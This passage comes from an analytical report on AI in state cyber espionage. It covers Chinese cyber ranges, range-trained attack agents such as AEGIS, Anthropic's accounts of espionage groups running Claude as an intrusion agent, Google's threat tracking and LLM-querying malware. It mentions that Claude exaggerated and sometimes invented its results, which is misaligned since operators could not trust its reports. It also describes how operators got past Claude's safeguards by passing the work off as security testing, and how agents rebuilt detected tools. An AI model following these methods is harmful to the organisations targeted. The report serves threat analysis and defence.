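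Many of these facilities have clearly defensive uses. At least six provinces have built ranges that simulate their "smart cities", where defenders can practise protecting traffic systems and surveillance cameras. An annual contest in Chengdu brings together teams from the military, utilities and private companies. In 2021, more than 30 teams competed for 32 hours to control simulated power, transport and water systems.

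Other ranges are more ambiguous. The national range at Guiyang can imitate industrial hardware and, according to a magazine affiliated with the industry ministry, has supported "national offensive and defensive exercises". Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen has a supercomputer, a range for AI, and a link to Li Jianhua, a professor who also runs a military-affiliated laboratory. In a 2018 article, Li argued that ranges should recreate networks quickly, which can help to plan attacks, and should use AI to support decisions. Expedition Cloud closely resembles Li's proposal, including the separation of networks, but nobody has shown that CyberPeace worked from it.

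Cary relied mostly on public Chinese documents, which show what a range can do more clearly than how people use it. In 2022, Cary could say only that attackers might rehearse on copies of real networks. Cary told The Record that the leaked files were the first Chinese documents in which foreign analysts had seen explicit language about targeting foreign networks.

Some companies that build ranges have also appeared in investigations of real hacking. Danowski and Benincasa, in *Simulation Meets Reality*, identified 120 Chinese firms that offer ranges or live attack-and-defence exercises, including i-Soon and Integrity Technology Group, both of which the United States has charged or sanctioned. Cary had described Integrity as the leading builder of smart-city ranges. Four years later, the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026),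 issued with two other American agencies and agencies from six other countries, stated that the company had enabled hackers linked to the Chinese government to steal data around the world. A company doing both kinds of work could easily put stolen network plans into its ranges, though this does not prove that Integrity does so.

### Locked Shields

The best-known Western exercise, Locked Shields, has almost the opposite design and exists to train defenders. NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE) has organised it every year since 2010. CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) reports that in the latest round more than 4,000 participants from 41 nations, in 16 teams, faced about 8,000 attacks over two days.

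The defending teams protect Berylia, an invented country, against a team that plays the hostile state of Crimsonia and attacks to give them practice. Each defending team protects more than 140 real and virtual machines, including industrial control systems and 5G equipment. The organisers score the defenders on how well they resist attacks, keep services running and report incidents.

| | Expedition Cloud | Locked Shields |
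|---|---|---|
| Network | Copies based on real opponents' systems | An invented country |
| Whose work counts | Reconnaissance and attack groups | Defending teams |
| Publicity | Known only through a leak | Announced each year, with sponsors |
| Records | Kept on an internal network | Researchers have published some |

This comparison of China with NATO's members is unfair because it sets a secret platform beside a public event, and Western governments may have secret platforms of their own. Cary guessed that perhaps fewer than seven countries have built this capability into their operations, with China "clearly among the best", which implies that others have too. China also has public exercises, and the organisers of the Chengdu contest modelled it on Locked Shields.

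### From recorded exercises to automated attacks

Cary and Vallaots think that China's recordings could help automate attacks. Cary called automation of offensive campaigns "the end goal". Vallaots compared the process to a chess computer, which tries many lines of play, finds the best and can then play on its own. The comparison holds only if every step in a series works.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
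|---|---|---|
| Copy the target network | The brief calls for templates of opponents' networks; nobody outside knows how accurate they are | Documented as a design |
| Record each attack | The platform logs traffic, system activity and decisions | Documented |
| Compare runs to find the best method | Analysts can replay and compare exercises | Documented |
| Turn the logs into data for a model | Researchers have done this for defence at Locked Shields | Conjecture for Expedition Cloud |
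| Build an agent that chooses and carries out the steps | The reported files contain no such agent | Conjecture |
| Succeed on the real network | The Record describes no such case | Conjecture |

Locked Shields provides the best public example of the fourth step. In *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation*, Dijk, Melella and colleagues (2025) released records of 20 million network connections and more than six million log entries from a practice round before the 2024 exercise. They knew the attacking side's 372 internet addresses, so they could label traffic as hostile or harmless, and a model can learn from those labels to tell the two apart. They warn that real attacks are subtler and more varied than those in exercises.

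To imitate a skilled team, an attacking model would have to learn from records of what the operators saw, what they did next and whether it worked. Expedition Cloud's logs appear to contain all of this. A developer could instead skip the training and let an agent search the logs for past attacks on equipment like the target's.

However, the platform may not produce many logs. If its 300 users formed 60 teams and each team completed one exercise a week for 50 weeks, it would log 3,000 exercises a year. With enough copies of the network, an agent could make that many attempts by itself much sooner. As He and colleagues noted, models that learn from their own verified successes can find strategies that people never demonstrated. A state that wants to automate attacks might therefore get more from the copied networks than from the logs.

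The experts' agreement should not count for too much, because both had read Li's 2018 article and their views are not fully independent. In the CSET survey, Cary had said the idea that ranges could generate training data was speculative. The Record also points out that chess has fixed rules and a clear result, while a cyber operation involves changing software and unpredictable people.

Since then, agents have advanced without any such archive, as GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy showed. Automated attacks on a network are now plausible, but this doesn't show that Expedition Cloud contributed to them. Its logs would probably be most useful now for providing knowledge that a general model lacks, such as the quirks of a particular country's power equipment.

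### AI agents on military ranges

The clearest public case of a military testing attacking agents on its own range comes from Singapore. In *AEGIS*, Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) sought to automate the preparation of attacks for a national defence exercise, because preparing two attacks had taken experts up to 30 person-months. They first tested Cochise and a general coding agent, both running Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a network of 46 machines without prior knowledge of the network. The coding agent gained a foothold in all three of its runs, but Cochise never did, and neither achieved lateral movement.

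The Singapore team then built AEGIS, a system with full access to every machine on the range. It could test each weakness separately before linking the ones that worked into a longer attack. Using an open-weight model, Kimi K2, it produced working attack routes in days, including one that took over the server that controls the network's accounts. The routes were simpler than those human experts wrote. They compromised three or four machines, compared with 11 and 28 in the experts' routes, and included no way to keep access. The system needed some human guidance to evade detection. The researchers think this was partly because it got no feedback on what defenders could see.

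Tung and colleagues built AEGIS to train defenders, and it needs credentials that an outside attacker would not have. But anyone who owns a copy of a foreign network has full access to that copy. An agent could work out a route through the copy, and operators could then try it on the original. An accurate copy would therefore be valuable even to a state whose agents cannot yet find their way through an unfamiliar network. The advantage has probably shrunk since these tests, as the researchers expected, because newer models have solved ranges without such access.

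Most other public work by governments concerns defence. *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*, by Blakely, Billings and colleagues, describes a 2022 exercise in which organisers gave a prototype defence agent to three of six teams, each responsible for a simulated power grid. Defence research bodies in Britain, the United States and Canada formalised a joint programme in 2024. According to *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025), the programme's aim is fully autonomous defence, with agents that learn by trial and error in simulated networks. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg and Sommestad (2026) tested automated responders in a scenario that Sweden's defence procurement agency created.

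The public record contains no documented test of a language-model agent on a Chinese state range. One of the few papers from the Guiyang range mentions using AI to plan attacks, without explaining how. Cary's *Robot Hacking Games* describes government-backed competitions for programs that find and exploit flaws automatically. A China-backed group has since used an AI penetration-testing agent against real targets, as Kapko reported in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026), but this does not show whether anyone trained or rehearsed the agent on a range.

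## Anthropic's reports on espionage operations that used Claude

Two Anthropic reports, from November 2025 and September 2026, describe in detail three real espionage operations that used Claude as an agent. Anthropic keeps records of how people use Claude, so it can see what an intruder asked for and how the model responded. Leaked files and range tests don't contain such records. Anthropic numbers the groups behind the operations with the prefix GTG, for "Generative Threat Group".

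### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded.

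The operators had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A person entered a target, and the framework divided the work among several copies of Claude, tracked their progress and carried their findings from one session to the next. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Once inside, it collected passwords, tested where they worked, moved to other machines and searched databases for valuable material. Most of the tools were open-source programs that penetration testers also use. The operators passed the operation off as legitimate security testing. This lie is hard to detect from any single task because testers and intruders take much the same steps.

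People kept control of three decisions: whether to move from reconnaissance to an attack, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and which data to take. In one example Anthropic gives, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours to find and exploit a flaw, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, while a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on the task.

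If Harbeck Pumps had been a target and had gone through both stages, an officer would have spent seven to 30 minutes on it. At that rate, all 30 targets would have taken at most 15 hours. Such approvals let a service control what its agents do, but they hardly limit how many organisations it can attack.

The approval times probably understate the human work, because Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Yu and colleagues found the same fault in research agents.

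Little is known about what the group gained. Claude searched one technology company's databases for proprietary information and took passwords and system configurations from other victims. Anthropic also saw signs that the group passed its continuing access to other teams. Anthropic named no victims and did not estimate the value of what they lost.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous abilities in its models, explained the attribution in sworn testimony to Congress in December 2025. The hearing record, House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), gives three grounds. The sophisticated network that the group used to hide its location provided technical evidence of its origin, its targets matched known Chinese interests, and its operators kept Chinese working hours, taking lunch breaks and national holidays off. Working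 hours are weak evidence, since they fit anyone in the time zone and are easy to fake. The technical evidence could be much stronger, but Anthropic has not published it.

### GTG-20006

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One of them, GTG-20006, had at least one Russian-speaking operator. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

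Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations as targets in the group's plans, reconnaissance and live operations. They included ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The number depends on what counts as a target, because the group also scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations.

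The group used Claude well before any intrusion to gather public information for target lists, set up phishing websites and servers, and help run the phishing campaigns. Claude also carried out parts of the intrusions itself, collecting passwords and moving through networks under the operators' direction. When security products detected the group's tools, its agents rebuilt them automatically. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and copied files from victims' cloud storage with no operator present. Claude then extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

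The results were much more concrete than in the 2025 case:

- The group took email records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute.
- It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system.
- From a North African government technology authority it took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies.
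- It broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, and used them to reach travellers' devices. Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers interested it most.

*Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that after the drone theft, the group also used Claude to reverse-engineer the stolen vision system. Over several days, this revealed the product's design, parts list and suppliers, as well as details of an unannounced product. A service that stole Harbeck's pump designs could do the same, and would learn which other suppliers to attack next.

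### GTG-10007

The third operation is harder to classify. Anthropic traced GTG-10007 to Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha, in Hunan province. It identified two of them as undergraduates in computing and communications engineering. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. Anthropic does not accuse either company of involvement. The news article *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes two undergraduates running the whole search for flaws, while Anthropic described a team.

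The group targeted about 50 organisations in education, retail, energy, health care, finance and government. It took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education technology company. It also entered a retailer's live systems and showed that it could change them, and retrieved names, telephone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

The group's most unusual activity was an automated search for zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, in security products and network equipment. Agents examined the software, identified possible weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested it on copies in the group's own laboratory and revised it until it worked. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, though Anthropic does not say how many the group confirmed. In a separate effort against one major security product,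 the operators validated several zero-days. They also tried to exploit the kinds of equipment they had studied when these were in use at foreign government organisations.

Thirteen other agents ran on a schedule and collected public material, such as military doctrine, American defence contracts and regional news. Another program summarised and scored this material in the style of an intelligence report.

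This collection is the best evidence of a link to the Chinese state. Anthropic considers the material consistent with state intelligence priorities, and a private criminal would have little use for military doctrine. The reconnaissance of foreign governments also suggests a link. The job search is weaker evidence, but it fits because Chinese ministries buy hacking services from private companies such as i-Soon.

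However, Anthropic says the operators did hands-on work only against victims in China. This is hard to reconcile with the records from Southeast Asia, unless an automated workflow retrieved them without much human help. Either way, the operators spent their own time attacking Chinese companies, which is unexpected for a team ordered to spy abroad. They may have wanted to make money, practise, or impress an employer. They might also have been a contractor's staff doing this on the side.

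Anthropic calls GTG-10007 an espionage operation but does not name an agency that directed or paid it. The evidence is at least as consistent with a group that hoped to sell to the state as with one that already worked for it. Records of payments or instructions, or servers shared with a known state group, would help settle the question.

### What people still did

The three operations divided the work differently, as the table shows.

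| Work | GTG-1002 | GTG-20006 | GTG-10007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | People entered each target | People made each targeting decision | People set the scope, and agents widened it with each sweep |
| Preparing tools | People built the framework and relied on existing programs | Agents built and revised custom tools, and people adjusted the workflows | People and agents developed custom malware and exploits |
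| Breaking in and moving around | Claude, with approval at set points | Claude, under the operators' direction | Agents, with operators joining once there was access to exploit |
| Handling what they collected | Claude sorted it, and people approved what to take | Claude extracted and organised it | Agents summarised public material, and people read the results |
| Work with nobody present | Hours at a time between approvals | Renewing access and copying files | Collecting public material and searching for flaws |

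Operators were closely involved in choosing targets and reviewing results in all three cases. Anthropic found the same in its other 2026 cyber cases, where people also decided how to make money from intrusions. The clearest exception is GTG-10007's reconnaissance, in which the findings from each round added targets to the next round. This is a small step towards agents choosing their own victims, although a person had decided which sectors to search.

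More autonomy did not mean more harm. Anthropic places GTG-20006, the Russian group, in the middle of its autonomy scale, below several criminal operations in which agents attacked many victims for hours or days with little supervision. Yet GTG-20006 has the longest list of confirmed thefts among the three espionage cases. Its operators knew what they wanted and directed Claude towards it. GTG-10007 let its agents do more unattended, but much of what they gathered was already public.

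The main benefit of a model to a government may currently be that one officer can run many operations at once, though the officer still has to know which targets, such as a particular drone company, are worth spying on.

### What "80 to 90 per cent" measures

The best-known claim about GTG-1002 is that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but Anthropic has described that work in several ways. Its full report applies the figure to "tactical" work, which excludes strategic supervision. Its public announcement, quoted by Information Age, applies the figure to the whole campaign. Graham told Congress that Claude had automated 80 to 90 per cent of the work that previously required humans, and in a prepared statement applied the figure to the campaign's tasks.

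Anthropic based the estimate on the number and speed of requests and on patterns of activity. At its peak the framework carried out several operations per second, far more than a person could type. This is good evidence of automation, but it does not show how much of the activity was useful. For example, if Claude tried an invented password on ten machines, that would count as ten actions without advancing the attack.

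The company's own examples do not reproduce the figure either. If the shorter times go together, Claude's share of the time spent on the first example was

60 ÷ (60 + 2) ≈ 0.97, or about 97 per cent.

The longer times in the second example give 360 ÷ (360 + 20), or about 95 per cent. Anthropic may have chosen unusually smooth examples or counted something other than time.

Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimated in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the operation would have needed about ten people without Claude. Graham similarly compared Claude to a ten-person team under one human operator, and called this a preliminary estimate. Ten workers out of 11 is about 91 per cent, so the comparison is probably the same rough percentage estimate in another form and adds little support to it.

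Klein also said that building the framework was the hardest part and that people did it. Leaving that out makes a large difference. Suppose the tactical work took 100 units of effort, of which Claude did 85, and that people had already spent 50 units on the framework. Claude's share of the whole operation would then be

85 ÷ 150 ≈ 0.57, or about 57 per cent.

If the group reused the framework for a second campaign of the same size, the share would rise to 170 ÷ 250, or 68 per cent. The 50 units are invented, but the calculation shows why a first campaign looks less automated than later ones. Anyone who can copy a finished framework avoids most of the work of building one.

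People built the system used in the operation, chose the targets, checked the results and approved each escalation. Anthropic's announcement therefore went too far in calling it the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention" (reproduced in Schneier, *AI as Cyberattacker*, 2025). Klein told CyberScoop that the operation was not fully automatic. The Republican chairmen who invited Anthropic to testify described it better, as "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, 2025).

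Academics disagreed over how much the AI's exact share of the work matters. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen doubted the 90 per cent figure and thought that existing scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial but was alarmed that the AI had largely coordinated them. Wilkes's argument is stronger, because an operator who spends minutes on each target can attack many more of them, whether the model does 60 or 90 per cent of the work. But Mitrokotsa's point about scripts remains unresolved, because Anthropic's report does not measure what the group could have done without Claude.

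### The missing technical evidence

Anthropic's 2025 report included no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as server addresses and the digital fingerprints of malicious files that other organisations can look for in their own networks. Security companies usually publish them with this kind of report. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and described only techniques that existing products already detect. The Stack collected harsher reactions and pointed out that the security firm Volexity had included such indicators a month earlier in a report on another group that used language models and had suspected links to China.

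Klein replied that Anthropic had shared its indicators privately with technology firms and research laboratories. Graham later testified that other leading AI developers had received them too. The recipients may therefore know much more than the public, but none of the accounts collected here includes independent confirmation of the 2025 intrusions.

Indicators such as a list of servers might have allowed a victim or another security company to confirm that the attacks took place, and perhaps to connect them to a known Chinese group, but they would not have shown how much of the work Claude did. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, also wanted evidence on that point, including examples of failures and how often people had to step in. Anthropic could have published counts of human interventions and of Claude's false claims without helping imitators, though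 releasing full records of the model's work would have been much riskier.

Some critics asked why Chinese spies would use a model from an American company that could watch them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a state group seeking secrecy would probably build its own system, and suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen, to send Washington a message. A simpler explanation, which Graham gave Congress, is that Claude was very good at this kind of work. Later events support Graham's explanation. Anthropic stopped the Russian group's activity after the 2025 report had made headlines around the world, so at least one serious espionage group evidently thought Claude was worth the risk of discovery.

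### What the 2026 report added

Anthropic answered some of this criticism in September 2026 with a new report that contains indicators of compromise and detailed analysis. Martin reported that security experts had largely applauded it. The indicators cover GTG-20006 but not GTG-10007, so outsiders will find it hardest to check the case with the weakest link to a state. Anthropic described which tasks the agents did and which decisions people made in each case. This is more informative than a percentage for the model's share of the work, which Anthropic did not give.

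The Russian case also has support from Microsoft (2026), which described the attacks on hotel Wi-Fi six weeks before Anthropic's report and attributed them to a branch of Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft based the attribution on technical similarities to the group's earlier operations and on the choice of victims. A third company, ReliaQuest, had reported part of the same activity on 23 July. It concluded that the hackers wanted the accounts of business travellers, a broader aim than the interest in Ukraine that Anthropic describes. The two aims are compatible, since business travellers include people who make drones.

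Microsoft can see things that Anthropic cannot, such as malware on customers' computers and logins to their email accounts. Its findings therefore make it very likely that the hotel campaign took place and that a Russian state group was responsible. They are weaker evidence for Anthropic's account of how the group used AI. Microsoft wrote that AI had supported "a significant portion" of the operations but gave no figure. Some of what it knew about the group's use of AI may have come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which it thanked for their help with the investigation.

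The attribution is not fully independent either, because Anthropic cited Microsoft's work on the hotel campaign and relied on agreement with public reporting. Microsoft's account leaves out the thefts of the North African identity records and the drone software, for which Anthropic remains the only source.

### Anthropic's interests and what it cannot see

Anthropic benefits if people believe that AI attacks are serious and that defenders need AI to stop them. It sells Claude to security companies, and it recommends AI for defence at the end of its 2025 report. At the congressional hearing, Graham also asked for government testing of models, better sharing of threat information and restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Fortune (2025) put the company's value at $183 billion at the time, so its reputation was worth a great deal. In its 2026 report, Anthropic also accuses several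 Chinese competitors of copying Claude's abilities, which gives it another commercial reason to present China as a threat.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further. The Stack quotes him accusing Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that open-source models would be regulated out of existence. LeCun had an interest too, as Meta competed with Anthropic and had released open-weight models. His accusation also doesn't fit the 2025 report well, because the report describes people getting past Anthropic's safeguards to misuse Claude, a closed model.

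Anthropic's reports disclosed unflattering facts: its product had helped spies break into government agencies, the company had taken up to two weeks to notice, and Claude had made up results. Graham repeated the main claims under oath. The disclosures and his testimony make it unlikely that Anthropic invented the operation, but they give less assurance that it chose the right emphasis. For example, the announcement used the figure "80 to 90 per cent" even though the framework had taken so much human work.

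Anthropic can also see only what people do with Claude. It acknowledged this in 2025, but still thought the case probably reflected how attackers use other leading models. That was a reasonable guess, and other companies have since reported similar activity. In any one operation, though, the operators may have done a lot by hand or with other models, which would make Claude's share of the work smaller than it appears to Anthropic. Once GTG-1002 had passed its access to other teams, Anthropic could no longer follow what those teams did with it.

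Anthropic picked these three operations because they were unusual, so they cannot show how common such espionage is or how fast it is growing. The company states that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. In the wider set of banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, few used Claude for lateral movement. Martin points out that the 2026 report gives no figures for the overall scale of misuse.

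The reports may also understate what a state can do now. Anthropic found that all the groups in the operations it reported in 2026 used models weaker than its strongest, Fable and Mythos. The company attributes this to additional safeguards on the strongest models. Its records also leave out anyone who runs an open-weight model.

David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, pointed out that the public knows about these operations only because Anthropic investigated and disclosed them, and that the headlines then linked Anthropic's product to the crimes. He expects companies to stop publishing such reports unless governments reward or require disclosure.

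## Google's tracking of state groups, and malware and servers found by others

Anthropic described three espionage operations in detail. Google has published less about each operation but has followed many more groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Analysts at the Google Threat Intelligence Group can see what attackers ask Gemini, Google's model. They also work with Mandiant's incident responders, so they can sometimes connect a question to the attack that followed.

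Disclosures of this kind began in February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had found five state groups using OpenAI's models and had closed their accounts. Two were Chinese, and one each came from Russia, Iran and North Korea. They mostly wanted help with research, translation and simple coding, and neither company saw a new kind of attack. The Russian group, APT28, which Western governments attribute to the GRU, had asked about satellite communications and radar. Sixteen months later, Google found the same group using malware that sent its own requests to a model.

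### From productivity gains to live agents

In its first report on the subject, in January 2025, Google concluded that attackers were using Gemini to work faster but had not gained new abilities. By November 2025, the Google Threat Intelligence Group thought that the misuse of AI had entered "a new operational phase", because some malware now queried a model while it was running. The group listed five malicious programs with AI features. Attackers had used three in real operations, and the other two were experiments. Google linked only one of the five to a named state group, APT28.

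In most of the other state cases, Google's analysts found the same productivity gains as in January. A suspected Chinese group consulted Gemini at every stage from reconnaissance to exfiltration, including on cloud systems it did not know well. A North Korean group that steals cryptocurrency used Gemini to write excuses in Spanish for rescheduling meetings. Iran's APT42 tried to build a tool that would answer plain-language questions about sensitive personal data, such as who owned a telephone number or where someone had travelled. The new phase appeared in a few pieces of malware, but most state groups had not reached it.

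Asking Gemini for help could also backfire. The Iranian group MuddyWater submitted a script containing its control server's address and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

In February 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group still had not seen any state group achieve "breakthrough capabilities", although Anthropic had described GTG-1002's use of Claude three months earlier. The February report contained better evidence that questions to Gemini led to attacks. An unidentified group searched for particular email accounts and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all of them, in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. A Chinese group, Temp.HEX, collected information on people in Pakistan and then included similar targets there in its next campaign. The evidence is much stronger for the first group, because it targeted the same accounts it had searched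 for.

State groups were also becoming interested in agents. China's APT31 tried out software that lets a model operate hacking tools while using Gemini to analyse weaknesses and draw up test plans against specific American targets. Another Chinese group, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week and tried to build an AI tool for finding flaws in code. Gemini did not comply when the group tried to create forbidden capabilities.

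By May 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing AI use on an "industrial scale". The suspected Chinese group that used agents against a Japanese technology firm had also used them against an East Asian cybersecurity platform. North Korea's APT45 had sent thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them, work that Google thought would be impractical without AI. Google also saw attackers experiment with a collection of more than 85,000 real flaws that a Chinese bug-reporting site had gathered between 2010 and 2016. These examples can help a model notice mistakes it would otherwise miss. This kind of work would give a service interested in Harbeck Pumps a stock of tested exploits before anyone had chosen the firm as a target.

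Google's September report was more cautious about full autonomy. According to SiliconANGLE, Google had not seen attackers deploy fully autonomous attack pipelines, and a China-linked espionage group that designed one with Gemini's help never got beyond trying to build it. CyberInsider reports a narrower claim, that Google had not seen a system both find and exploit zero-days against real targets without human help. The narrower claim fits other evidence better, since the security firm Sysdig had already documented what it considered a fully autonomous ransomware operation in July.

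John Hultquist, the Google group's chief analyst, went further, saying attackers' use of AI was now so common that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" (ITPro, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). This is a sensible working assumption for a defender, but Google did not base it on a count of attackers.

At the end of October, Google and Mandiant published *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), which gives advice on intrusions by attackers who use agentic penetration-testing frameworks. Two weeks later, Google announced what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that monitored changes to widely used software. When a vendor published a fix, the system worked out what the flaw had been, wrote an exploit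 and used it, with no person involved. Because it worked from published fixes, it mainly threatened organisations that were slow to update, whereas a system that finds zero-days would also threaten those that update at once.

Google did not name a group or a state. The same report mentions a China-linked group that was building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage, and attackers who used open-source frameworks against an American aerospace organisation and targets in Asia. Kapko reported that a China-backed group had also used an AI penetration-testing agent against real targets. So by November 2026 there was good evidence that state groups were using agents in live operations, but Google's only example of an attack without human involvement had no known link to a government.

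Google has a commercial interest in making this threat sound alarming. Its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) sums up the situation as "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived" and also promotes the company's AI security product. But Google had the same product interests when it found less and published more cautious reports in February and September, which makes its change of judgement easier to believe.

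Other companies' assessments have moved in the same direction. In October 2025, OpenAI still saw attackers mostly adding AI to old methods to work faster. In 2026, Microsoft credited AI with a large part of the work in the Russian attacks on hotel Wi-Fi.

### Criminal and unattributed cases

Several of the most striking AI-assisted attacks have no known connection to a state. Criminals planned to use the zero-day exploit that Google reported in May 2026, and a suspected criminal ran the agents that harvested thousands of credentials in under six hours. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes how another attacker used Claude Code and a second agent program, OpenClaw, to help scan millions of targets. Investigators confirmed more than 900 successful exploits. The attacker broke in wherever possible, then sorted the victims and concentrated on some of them.

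The fully automated attack in November looks more like the work of criminals than of a government, though the evidence is thin. Its apparent targets were French websites in media, entertainment and education, which are not obvious priorities for a spy. One of its scripts removed other hackers' access, as a criminal competing for the same victims might do. The only published link to Russia is that comments in the code are in Russian, a language that many criminals speak and that anyone could use in a comment.

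Otto also reports that the new tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave a lot of evidence, which matters less to a criminal than to an intelligence service. Criminals may therefore use fully autonomous tools before most spies do, even if both have the same models. Anthropic's cases fit this explanation, since several criminal operations gave their agents more freedom than the Russian espionage group did.

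AI-written attacks can appear in large numbers without many of them working. On 21 October 2026, developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work, and Google thinks AI probably generated them. The number of zero-days in real use is more worrying. Google counted 22 that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI may well have contributed to the rise, but the count covers every kind of attacker and does not show how they found the flaws.

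### Malware that queries a model

The best evidence that does not depend on an AI company's records comes from malware. Ukraine's government computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described a malware program called LameHug in July 2025 after officials received it by email. The Google Threat Intelligence Group, which calls it PROMPTSTEAL, reported that it was the first malware Google had seen querying a language model in live operations.

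LameHug posed as an image generator. While the victim used it, the malware requested commands from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran them. It reached the model through Hugging Face, probably with stolen credentials. The commands collected information about the computer and copied documents, which the malware sent to the attackers.

The malware proves that someone built a language model into a working attack tool and used it against Ukraine. Investigators can see the model's use directly in the program, without judging whether the code looks machine-made. The attribution is also fairly firm. CERT-UA linked the malware to APT28 with moderate confidence, and Google named the group without that qualification.

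It is much less clear that the model helped. LameHug sent it fixed requests for routine tasks that programmers have automated for decades. The model did not choose the target, decide which documents mattered or react to what it found, so LameHug was not an agent. Relying on Hugging Face also gave the attackers a new weakness, because the company could have cut off their access. At Harbeck, an unexpected connection from the purchasing clerk's laptop to an AI service might have revealed the intrusion.

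APT28 evidently saw some promise in the method, since Google found newer versions of the malware. The group may have been experimenting on real victims, a risk that a wartime intelligence service can take.

No other malware in Google's reports that queries a language model is linked as firmly to a government. PROMPTFLUX was designed to have Gemini rewrite its code, but it was unfinished and could not compromise a device. Its file names suggested a criminal author. HONESTCUE requested part of its code from Gemini, and Google suspects that one person or a small group with modest skills developed it. PROMPTSPY, an Android program, comes closer to an agent because it sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and acts on the reply. The Google Threat Intelligence Group did not attribute it to a state in its May 2026 account.

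### KONNI and the trouble with judging by style

When malware has no built-in connection to a model, investigators often have only its code to show whether a model helped write it. In January 2026, the Israeli security company Check Point described a backdoor (a program that gives an intruder continuing access) used by KONNI, a group linked to North Korea. KONNI targeted software developers who might have access to cryptocurrency projects. Check Point concluded that a model had probably written the backdoor, because the code was unusually tidy and well documented and one comment read like a model's instruction to its user to fill in a project identifier.

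Check Point attributed the campaign to KONNI because the tools and methods resembled the group's earlier work. That evidence is separate from the style of the code, so the attribution could be right even if a person wrote all the code. This evidence is weaker than finding the operators' accounts or payments, since groups can copy each other's tools.

Tidy code alone is weak evidence that a model wrote it. Some programmers write careful comments, and some companies require them. Models learned the style from such people. An attacker may also have copied the code from a public project whose author used a model.

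The following example, with invented numbers, shows how much an investigator can learn from style. Suppose that models write 30 per cent of new malware, and that the tidy style appears in 80 per cent of model-written programs and 20 per cent of human ones. The probability that a model wrote a tidy program is then

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63, or about 63 per cent.

Now suppose that the program also contains a mistake typical of models, which appears in 10 per cent of tidy model-written programs and only 0.1 per cent of tidy human ones. The probability becomes

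(0.24 × 0.1) ÷ (0.24 × 0.1 + 0.14 × 0.001) ≈ 0.99, or about 99 per cent.

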